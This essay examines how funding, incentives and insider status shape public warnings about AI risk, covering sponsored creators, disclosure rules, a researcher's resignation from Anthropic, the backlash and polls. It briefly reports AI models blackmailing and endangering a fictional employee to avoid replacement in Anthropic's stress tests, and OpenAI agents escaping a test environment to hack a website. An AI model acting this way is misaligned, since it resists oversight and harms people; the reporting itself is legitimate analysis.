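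He did not make up the detail, and Lawfare, which publishes legal and security commentary, also wrote that the models were willing to attempt "murder". But a title is too short to explain that the employee did not exist. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes the scenarios as artificial and designed to stress-test the models, and reports that the company knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

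People who watched the video learned more than people who only saw the title. In the transcript in Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), Spartz opened with the claim that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee", then explained that researchers had set up the situation. He also said that an explicit instruction cut one model's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. Yet he called the prompts "totally neutral", which is misleading because Anthropic had built the scenarios to put the models under pressure.

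Creators have a financial incentive to seek views. Spartz wrote in 2025 that long videos earn roughly $3 to $10 in advertising per 1,000 views, so 10 million views would bring in $30,000 to $100,000, before any sponsorship. A flop earns almost nothing, and the advertising money doesn't depend on whether viewers believe the video or come away with an accurate idea of the test. Someone who sincerely thinks AI could kill everyone also wants as many viewers as possible, so both motives are reasons to choose the more alarming word. In the Manifund funding proposal *AI safety YouTube channel*, the maker of the channel SciencePetr warns that the project could fail if chasing reach "dilutes the seriousness" that made it worth funding.

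It is less clear whether the new title caused the success. YouTube's recommendations might have picked up the video for another reason, such as a rise in public interest in AI, and nobody knows how it would have done under the old title. Spartz is also the only source for the story. A creator could measure a title's effect on clicks by showing each version to a randomly chosen group of viewers. But the more lurid title might attract more people and convince a smaller share of them, or make them trust the channel less the next time, and someone would have to survey the viewers to find that out.

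Other creators may copy the tactic without waiting for such a test. Spartz told the story on stage in Berkeley, at an event for creators learning to make videos about AI. By then he had begun shifting from industry news to stories about how superhuman AI might take over the world, because, he said, stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

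## Case reports of creators paid to speak about AI

Some groups pay creators to warn about AI, and others pay creators to promote it. Reporters and critics have described several of these arrangements in detail. Most became news because somebody objected to them, so they may not be typical.

### ControlAI and SciShow

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, according to its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*. The videos on its YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. An episode it sponsored on SciShow, Hank Green's popular science channel, drew 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said that creators could help close a "massive awareness gap" because so many people now get their information from them.

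Green told the newspaper that he wanted to help viewers understand a powerful technology by exposing them to a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, whose guests included critics of AI hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", but called himself very optimistic and the technology very weird.

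So Green took ControlAI's money without sharing its main fear. That isn't necessarily dishonest, since someone can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still think its developers don't control it well enough. But viewers who take the episode as a sign that Green himself expects extinction are giving it too much weight.

In December 2025 a blogger criticised the video in *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (fromjason.xyz, 2025), an essay for Green's fans. The blogger objected that the sponsor paid for the whole subject, whereas a gadget reviewer usually picks a topic and then inserts an advertisement. The essay doesn't accuse SciShow of hiding the sponsorship, but disclosure doesn't fully answer the objection, because viewers who know about the sponsor still can't tell what Green would have made without it. It is unclear who had the final say over the script.

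According to the essay, Green read the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement almost word for word but left out "extinction", so viewers heard a milder statement than the one the experts had signed. The video's description also omitted the word, although the ControlAI page it linked to used it three times. The blogger suspects that the aim was to worry viewers enough to click on the link but not enough to ask questions. Green may instead have been unwilling to repeat a claim he doubted, which would suggest that ControlAI did not dictate the script.

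Other parts of the essay are weaker. The blogger claims that Nobel laureates signed a different document from the one Green cited, but Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, signed the 2023 statement. The essay quotes Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs and thinks ControlAI acts like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". A front for the industry would be unlikely to campaign for a ban on the technology the leading companies are trying to build, although strict licensing could protect large AI companies from competitors. The blogger's complaint that ControlAI's funding is hard to trace may be fair.

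### Grants and fellowships for creators

The Future of Life Institute started a programme in 2025 to fund digital media about AI safety, and had supported 30 projects by April 2026. The programme's application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Some of the videos that such groups fund explain how researchers measure AI's progress, or describe existing systems that behaved unexpectedly, rather than covering the direst forecasts.

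The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60 per cent of what they publish must be about AI's effects on society. This can include automation at work as well as catastrophe. About a dozen fellows finished in spring 2026, including former climate activists and someone who had recently made videos about books. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok as JatGPT and mainly covers AI and jobs. About 70 per cent of her audience are women, and she thinks her followers might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community.

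The 60 per cent rule covers the subject of the posts but not the opinions in them, so it would allow a fellow to spend eight weeks arguing that fears of extinction are overblown. But the organisers choose the fellows and decide who they hear from, and the closing event featured people who think AI could kill everyone.

A quota can also mislead viewers even if every post is sincere. If a book reviewer starts devoting six posts in ten to AI, her followers may conclude that she finds the subject urgent, when the fellowship is part of the reason. They could allow for that if she told them about the fellowship, but The Philadelphia Inquirer doesn't mention any rule requiring fellows to disclose it.

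### Sabine Hossenfelder's video about an offer

Sabine Hossenfelder is a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel where she judges scientific claims, often harshly. In early September 2026 she released a video titled "I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us". Worrall (2026) soon promoted the video in a post of the same title on Watts Up With That?, a website that disputes warnings about climate change, and wrote of a "tangled web of murky motives".

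Hossenfelder's title implies that somebody wanted to pay her to state a particular conclusion. The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) writes in *Everybody Who Isn’t “Viewers Like You”* that philanthropists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to make donations do as much good as possible, were offering YouTubers grants for educational content about AI risk and had approached her. A grant to explain a risk is different from a fee for saying that AI will kill people. The post includes neither the terms of the offer nor a reply from the funders, so readers can't tell which she was offered. The title alone isn't good evidence of the terms, because creators write titles to attract clicks.

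4gravitons thinks offering the grant to Hossenfelder was a mistake but would have been normal for many other creators. He distinguishes truth-tellers, who teach what is already known, from truth-seekers, whose audiences want their independent judgement. Government departments, foundations and companies have long paid for children's programmes on US public television to teach particular subjects, and few people mind. Hossenfelder's followers, some of whom pay her directly, want to know what she thinks of an idea, so the grant would undermine what they follow her for. 4gravitons acknowledges that on YouTube it isn't always obvious which kind a creator is.

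The distinction is harder to apply to AI risk than to children's television. A grant to teach letters and numbers doesn't favour either side of a dispute. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, so even a presenter who only wants to teach the subject has to decide which of them to trust.

Hossenfelder turned the money down, which gave viewers some evidence that funders don't decide her opinions. But making a video about the refusal could also benefit her, because her paying followers value independence. The refusal also doesn't show that she is free from other pressures, such as the wish to please those followers.

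### Build American AI

The best-documented payer on the industry side is Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry. Build American AI campaigns for federal instead of state regulation. The super PAC has to disclose its donors but the nonprofit doesn't, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Still, election records cited in Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* show that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. The super PAC's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

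Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's media programme, at $100,000 a month, would take more than 40 years to spend that much. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two sides, because others besides the institute fund warnings about AI. Build American AI also pays for ordinary advertising, such as a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, so not all of its money goes to creators.

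In spring 2026, Taylor Lorenz described the group's influencer campaign in WIRED's *Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In one Instagram video, the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle told her 1.4 million followers that the country needed to invest in "American-made AI". She labelled the post as an advertisement but did not name Build American AI, which had paid for it, so her followers might have assumed the sponsor was a company selling an app.

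IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that the campaign also encouraged influencers to present China's progress in AI as a risk to American jobs, data privacy and national security. So Build American AI suggested at least some of the themes, though it is unclear whether it wrote or approved the final words. These messages were also warnings about AI, but they blamed a foreign competitor and recommended building more AI at home. Groups on both sides therefore have a reason to pay people to warn about AI.

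There is little evidence of how Strahle's followers reacted. The published criticism came from opponents of the industry, such as the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. In its press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad Campaign* (2026), the group complained of "undisclosed influencer ads" and of attempts to recruit left-of-centre influencers. Strahle had disclosed that she was paid, but not who paid her.

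Transformer also criticises Public First Action, a group on the other side, for describing its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which was worth $380 billion.

### Influencers who probably worked for Urban Legend

In November 2026, Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in Model Republic, described a larger and less open operation. Dowdell found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money, over more than a year, to link to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. The campaigns appeared to run through Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm.

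Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies. *The Influence Machine* notes that the nonprofit's founder, Tyler Johnston, has also been in a legal dispute with OpenAI, which subpoenaed him. The publisher therefore had an interest in finding misconduct. But Dowdell explained how he traced the links and published his data, so readers can check his work without having to trust him.

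He started with the links in the posts. They usually sent readers to the article by way of a brief redirect through mycreator.studio, a tracking address that included codes for the influencer and the campaign. Many of the final page addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. In 2021, links on another domain that WIRED later tied to the firm had also passed through mycreator.studio.

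This is strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked the posts. The evidence of payment is less direct. In a 2023 copy of its web application, the firm promised creators fees for "conversions", such as clicks and sign-ups, and one influencer who had shared more than a hundred tracked links invited others to become paid influencers through the firm. There is less evidence of who the clients were. Several articles defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, for example, but many people besides Nvidia wanted those sales to go ahead. Urban Legend declined to comment.

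Most of the posts carried no disclosure. One was labeled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Some of the articles were probably also paid for. The website Trending Politics, for example, contributed five articles and had filed four of them as sponsored. A reader could therefore follow a paid recommendation to a paid article and mistake them for two independent opinions.

Dowdell counted at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. Only three of the articles they promoted urged caution about AI. Many of the others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", so the industry wasn't united behind them. Influencers paid by the click earn money when people open a link, whether or not those people believe what they read. Drew Spartz's advertising income similarly depended on how many people watched his video.

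### What US disclosure rules cover

Under the Federal Trade Commission's guides on endorsements, someone who recommends a product must disclose any material connection to the seller. A connection such as a payment, free gift or job is material if it could affect how much the audience believes the recommendation. Speakers don't have to disclose connections that the audience would expect. Since 2023 the commission has defined a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure as one that is hard to miss and easy to understand.

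*Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) reports that the commission's guidance for influencers does not cover political partnerships, and that the Federal Election Commission's disclaimer requirements usually don't cover influencers' posts either. If OpenAI paid a creator to recommend ChatGPT, the creator would have to disclose the payment. ControlAI and Build American AI promote policies, so the creators they pay probably don't have the same duty.

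Platform rules can make creators less open about being paid. TikTok bans paid political content, so a creator who labels a political post as paid draws attention to the violation. In a test for NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), 35 per cent of the TikTok influencers approached agreed to promote election candidates without disclosing payment. Influencers might behave differently if the subject were AI.

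Even when the commercial rules apply, many creators don't follow them. In *Turning Trust to Transactions*, Sun, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined 2 million YouTube videos from 2015 to 2024, focusing on affiliate links, which pay the creator when a viewer clicks and buys something. Of about 140,000 English-language videos with such links, 12 per cent had a disclosure that clearly met the Federal Trade Commission's standard and 54 per cent had none. The rest had vague or incomplete disclosures, such as the words "affiliate link" with no mention of payment.

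Clear disclosure rose from 5.5 per cent of these videos before 2018 to 14.5 per cent afterwards. In the later period, the rate was 10.8 per cent for channels with more than a million subscribers, compared with 14.8 per cent for those with fewer than 100,000. Across the whole decade, science and technology videos had the highest rate, at 20.3 per cent, while the rate for news and politics was 3.6 per cent. Creators talk about AI in both categories.

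Sun and colleagues looked only at written disclosures, so they would count a creator who named a sponsor aloud but not in the description as having disclosed nothing. Creators can also forget a commission on a camera more easily than a fee for a whole episode. Disclosure is therefore probably more common in sponsored videos about AI than their figures suggest.

Sun and colleagues recommend building disclosure into the platforms. Among videos from YouTube's shopping section, where the site adds a notice that a product link "earns commission", 62 per cent disclosed clearly. The researchers counted that notice as a clear disclosure by definition, so part of the improvement was guaranteed. Still, an automatic notice doesn't depend on the creator remembering or wanting to add one. YouTube has records of purchases through its own shop, but it would have no record of a nonprofit's private payment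 to a creator.

### Whether sponsors buy opinions

David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI adviser, has accused wealthy donors of manufacturing public distrust of AI. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he called a $1 billion plot by billionaires from the effective altruism movement (Fortune, 2025). He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped the organisations that warn of AI catastrophe. Her work can help show who funds whom, but not that the money made the public afraid.

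Payments to creators came too late to explain much of the fear. Most US voters already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, two years before the Future of Life Institute began its media programme. Donors' earlier spending could have had some influence, but most of it targeted elite institutions. Sacks also has an interest in the debate, since he launched a super PAC on AI. Dowdell also links him to Innovation Council Action, whose senior policy adviser wrote some of the articles that the influencers promoted.

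A common reply to such accusations is that sponsors fund people who already agree with them. Linzer and colleagues note that payment and sincere belief often coincide. The table shows how far the known cases support that reply.

| Arrangement | What the money supported | What is known about the speakers' own views |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI and SciShow | An episode on losing control of AI, with a link to the sponsor's campaign | Green takes the warnings seriously but leans against extinction |
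| Frame Fellowship | Eight weeks of posts, 60% of them on AI and society | Most fellows were new to AI safety |
| Build American AI | Posts praising American AI or warning about China's | Not reported |
| Urban Legend | Links to chosen articles, probably paid by the click or action | Not reported |

None of these cases clearly shows a sponsor paying someone who already shared its view. ControlAI worked with Green despite his doubts about extinction. It also approached Brown, who disliked what he learned about the group and became one of its critics. But there is no sign that ControlAI's money changed Green's opinion, since he told a national newspaper that he leaned against the group's main claim.

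Sponsorship seems more likely to have affected what Green covered. He had interviewed Nate Soares without a sponsor, so his interest in the subject didn't depend on ControlAI's money. The payment may still have led him to make an episode he would otherwise have made later or not at all, and to send viewers to ControlAI instead of another group. He could believe everything he said in such a video even if the sponsor had influenced what he chose to say.

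If a creator sounds just as worried about AI in unsponsored videos as in sponsored ones, the payment probably made little difference to their opinion. This is harder to check for Urban Legend's influencers, because most of their paid posts had no label. They also apparently earned money for each click, so they had a reason to share a link whatever they thought of the article.

### Hank Green's research with ChatGPT

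Audiences also judge how creators work. Randolph's *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators* describes a backlash against Green in August 2026 that was unrelated to sponsors. Some viewers noticed the phrase "I appreciate the pushback" in one of his videos and suspected that a chatbot had written it. Green said the line was his own, but he apologised for relying heavily on ChatGPT to research his scripts. He called his relationship with the tool "not healthy" and planned to make videos more slowly.

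The viewers were wrong about the phrase, but Green did use AI a lot, as they suspected. Their complaint was partly about his expertise. People who trust a science presenter tend to assume that he has read the research and chosen what matters, but a chatbot that finds and summarises papers may have made many of those choices. Its selection could distort a script even if the presenter has no financial stake in the subject. For a video on AI risk, viewers might also wonder whether an OpenAI product is a neutral guide.

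Other science communicators disagreed about which uses of AI were acceptable. Joe Hanson, who hosts *Be Smart* on the US public broadcaster PBS, said he had used AI to get through complex subjects. He didn't think one rule would suit every audience, but said creators should be honest about what they do and listen to the reaction. Raven Baxter, a molecular biologist, preferred to ask other scientists about topics outside her expertise.

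Whether viewers object to a creator's sponsorship or use of ChatGPT depends on what they expected. Similarly, the Federal Trade Commission requires people to disclose only the connections that an audience wouldn't expect. If a creator has always said that sponsors pay for some episodes and that software helps with the reading, viewers have less to discover later.

### Comments and the wider audience

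A controversy shows that some people are angry, but not how many. Even if 2,000 people had written hostile comments under the SciShow episode, that would be only about one for every 900 views. The other viewers might have agreed with the video, found it dull or stopped trusting Green without commenting. Green's apology over ChatGPT doesn't show how many viewers were upset either, since a creator who cares about his audience may apologise to a small group.

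The people who publicise a controversy are also unlikely to be typical of the audience. The Tech Oversight Project already opposed the companies behind Build American AI, and Watts Up With That? was already hostile to scientists who warn of disaster. The blogger who criticised Green wrote for his fans, but watched the video three times and took notes, which an average viewer would not do.

It is impossible to tell from accusations of bias which creators took money. Linzer and colleagues report that commenters now regularly accuse creators of taking payment for political posts that nobody paid for. Sponsored and unpaid videos that take the same side could therefore attract similar complaints. Hossenfelder's story may add to the problem by making viewers suspicious of every creator who worries about AI.

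Surveys include people who never post comments. Linzer and colleagues cite a July 2026 poll by the Rainey Center in which 48 per cent of US voters said campaigns should not be allowed to pay influencers to promote candidates, even with disclosure. Three-quarters were concerned about creators who post about politics while taking money from a campaign, a political committee or a platform. But people can disapprove of a practice and still trust a presenter they like, much as the Dutch psychiatrists were wary of company funding but barely lowered their rating of the trial they were shown.

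## Case reports of warnings from inside AI companies

People who work at AI companies know more than almost anyone else about what the newest systems can do. They may also gain if the public thinks those systems are powerful, or if governments impose rules that rivals find hard to meet. This combination makes their warnings hard for outsiders to judge.

### The hype argument

Some critics think the warnings are advertising. When company leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, Douglas Rushkoff wrote that they were essentially saying "hold me back!", according to Popular Science. People say this in a bar when they want others to think they would win a fight. A customer who hears that a product might overpower humanity may conclude that it is powerful enough to do routine work such as bookkeeping.

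Other critics think the companies want rules that would hurt their competitors. Mike Masnick argued this on his blog Techdirt in July 2026, after Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic, which has never released such a model, did not sign. Anthropic said it opposed a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick argued that it wanted to ban everything that makes them good. Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for stronger oversight of AI, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

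That donation is hard to explain as advertising, since a company that only wanted to seem powerful would not need laws to pass. It fits equally well with the theory that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals and with the company's own account that AI is dangerous and needs rules.

### Replies to the hype argument

Some insiders have given up money or a position to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks. As with other statements against interest, such a sacrifice is better evidence that the speaker is sincere than that the warning is correct.

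Scientists with no AI product to sell have given similar warnings, and a company's marketing can't explain why they agree. But they are not fully independent, because much of what outsiders know about the newest models comes from the companies' own reports. Any exaggeration there could mislead these scientists too.

Many people in the industry also play the danger down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, reports on a campaign against tougher AI laws and the politicians behind them. If fear helped sell AI, or if regulation reliably protected the largest companies, the campaign's backers would have little reason to spend so much on preventing regulation. Their spending is evidence against the idea that the whole industry uses warnings as a tactic. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic doesn't, because Anthropic presents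 itself as the careful company and could profit from fear even if other companies, such as Nvidia, would not.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Shortly before 8 p.m. New York time on 8 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic. Within 20 minutes, he posted his own statement on X from an account with almost no earlier activity. Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that published a long attack on him, puts his time at Anthropic at five months at most.

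Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. He said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives express more fear in private than in the press. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

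Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake. In Coxon's account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and private companies should not be making that decision alone.

Being an insider makes Coxon more credible on some of these claims than on others. He heard what his colleagues said in private, so he is a good witness to their fears. He also saw how two companies work, though he gave few details that anyone could check. His experience gives him less of an advantage over outside experts in predicting whether AI will kill people.

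### What he gave up

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, according to an Axios report cited in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini argues that this protects him from being accused of preaching restraint while waiting to make millions when Anthropic goes public.

The Daily Wire describes the same loss less generously, as stock that won't vest. Technology companies often let employees keep their shares only after a minimum period, so someone who leaves after a few months may forfeit them whatever the reason. Forfeiting them still costs money, but it is a consequence of leaving early rather than a separate sacrifice. The Daily Wire also notes that there is no sign he gave up any shares he may hold in OpenAI. If he does hold some, the ban he suggested could make them worth less.

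### Colleagues and politicians

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He thought the risk from present models was low. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate".

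These replies support Coxon's claim about what people at Anthropic believe. They are weaker evidence that the belief is true, because the four men shared an employer and probably many of the same arguments. They are also poor evidence for the Daily Wire's view that the company was staging a panic, since sincere colleagues would have endorsed him too. If Anthropic had denied everything, suspicious readers could have called that a cover-up.

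Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The response was bipartisan, as Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, but by a count in The Daily Wire, only three of the 22 US governors and members of Congress who responded with calls to regulate AI were Republicans. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

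The leaders of the companies Coxon had criticised did not dismiss him. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the top US AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

### Complaints about detail and motive

Several journalists who cover AI thought Coxon had said too little. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of managers ignoring warning signs, and named no project that regulators could stop. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she expected to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no private information about either company.

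Because the warning lacked detail, the public had to rely on the word of Coxon and his colleagues. A leaked document can persuade people who distrust the leaker, but a general warning depends on trust in the speaker. Coxon may have had innocent reasons for not giving more detail. He may have been bound by confidentiality agreements, and his main worry was about systems that don't exist yet. Forlini also sees a possible benefit, since other researchers may find it easier to speak if nobody expects them to bring proof.

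The Daily Wire goes further and calls the resignation "an op" on Anthropic's behalf. It relies partly on research by Parker Thayer, who found that officers of three nonprofits had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. All three have links to funding from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The article also argues that Anthropic was losing ground to OpenAI's newest model and wanted regulation to hold back its competitors. Coxon denied on Fox News that he had coordinated his resignation with anyone.

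The announcement was certainly prepared to some extent, because a newspaper needs advance notice to publish an exclusive about a resignation. Allies may also have been told in advance. But people who work full-time on AI policy would notice such a story quickly and want to share it anyway. A common donor doesn't show that Anthropic gave any orders. The supposed motive is also weak, because a ban on improving capabilities would stop Anthropic from overtaking OpenAI, although it would also stop Anthropic from falling further behind.

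Despite its accusation, The Daily Wire says the danger deserves to be taken seriously whether or not the people warning about it are sincere.

### Earlier warnings that drew less attention

Several insiders had given such warnings before Coxon, and most of them were better known. The table uses the figures Lichtenberg gives for earlier warnings.

| Date | Speaker | Warning | Reported views |
|---|---|---|---|
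| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, leaving Google | Put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20% | No figure |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 staff of AI companies | Asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI | No figure |
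| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Over 150 million in two days |

Zeteo reported 24.1 million views, which was presumably an early count. By 25 September the total had reached 173 million. X can count the same person more than once, so fewer than 173 million people saw the post, and many of them will have scrolled past it.

Expertise can't explain the difference. Hinton has a Nobel Prize, and the signatories of the July letter included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, whereas Coxon was a little-known junior researcher. Resigning can't explain it either, since Sharma had left the same company seven months earlier and got less than a hundredth as many views over the same length of time.

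### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. Polls found that US opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed having one nearby. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year. People who were already angry with the industry may have been more receptive to warnings that it was endangering them, though most objections to data centres concern matters such as electricity bills rather than the risk of extinction.

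A recent incident may also have made the warning easier to believe. OpenAI's agents had escaped a restricted test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini thinks this gave the public a concrete example of AI going rogue. A similar account seemed to help in Engagious' focus groups.

The July letter had far less impact than Coxon's statement, even though it came after both the turn against data centres and the escape, so those conditions were not enough by themselves. Coxon was also a young man who had quit his job, and his statement included the words "kill us all" and came with a newspaper exclusive and a round of television interviews. He compared the development of AI with *Terminator* in an interview with CBS (CBS News, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill*, 2026). Any of these could have made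 the difference, and one successful case isn't enough to tell which.

Luck may have played a large part too. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. In a related process called an information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed something and reasonably give that more weight than their own judgement. A small accident, such as which accounts share a post first, can start either one. Cascades can spread both true and false warnings, so the size of Coxon's audience does not show whether he was more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

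### Who was behind the backlash

Industry figures had questioned the motives of AI safety groups well before Coxon resigned. In October 2025, OpenAI was sending subpoenas to nonprofits such as Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. According to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company found it suspicious that several groups had opposed its restructuring after Elon Musk sued over it.

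Similar accusations multiplied after 8 September. To find out who was making them, Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All nine had existed before but spiked right after the resignation and Amodei's essay.

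Johnston concludes that much of the backlash came from an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. He names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Alliance for the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast. He acknowledges that commentators with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, also posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. He accepts that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too.

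The analysis shows that people with a stake in the industry took part in the criticism, but not how much of it they produced. Johnston selected accounts because they were pushing the narrative, and a keyword search can miss critics who use other words. Someone else might also have sorted some of the posts into different lines of attack. A spike in posts across many accounts may come from people reacting to the same news rather than from coordination. Thayer also infers coordination from quick posting and shared connections, so the evidence against Coxon's supporters has the same weakness. Researchers could test both accusations by applying the same method to accounts on each side.

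Johnston published his analysis in Model Republic, which belongs to his own campaign group, The Midas Project, so he is not a neutral observer. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes an earlier investigation in which he found that an AI had probably written a supposed reporter's email to Encode. Model Republic reported in November that some of the articles Urban Legend's influencers shared also attacked "AI doomers".

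However, money doesn't guarantee influence. Innovation Council Action announced a $100 million budget, but Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found that it had produced little beyond a defunct political committee and a YouTube video that flopped.

The criticisms vary in quality. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to the online disinformation researchers it accuses of censorship. It objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR tests models well. It also calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator, and it is fair to ask whether any organisation meant to check a company independently is too close to that company.

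### Polls before and after the resignation

The attention and the political response are well documented, but no poll shows that Coxon changed what people believe. A Politico poll of 2,064 US adults on 13–15 September found that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". But many of the 63 per cent may have held that view already, and there is no earlier result for the same question to compare with.

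The same poll offers the best measure of how many Americans accept the hype argument. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. In the Quinnipiac University Poll two weeks later, 74 per cent had little or no trust in these leaders. Together, the two polls imply that at least a fifth of Americans distrust AI leaders but still think their warnings are sincere.

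The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison also comes from Quinnipiac, which found in late September that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This is evidence against a large general shift in opinion, but the question was about daily life, and someone could become more afraid of extinction while still finding a chatbot useful.

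YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent three years later, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the resignation, because other news from those years could also have affected the answers. It does suggest that the political agreement on AI's dangers in earlier polls may be breaking down. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious in a further survey on 18–21 September.

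Coxon may have drawn attention to a fear that many people already had. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended three months before the resignation, 27 per cent thought human extinction by AI was likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Johnston reports that after Coxon's post, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's prominence among the public had risen more in a week than in the previous year. Repeating Jain's two questions would show whether belief had risen along with attention, although the answers would now also reflect other events since September.
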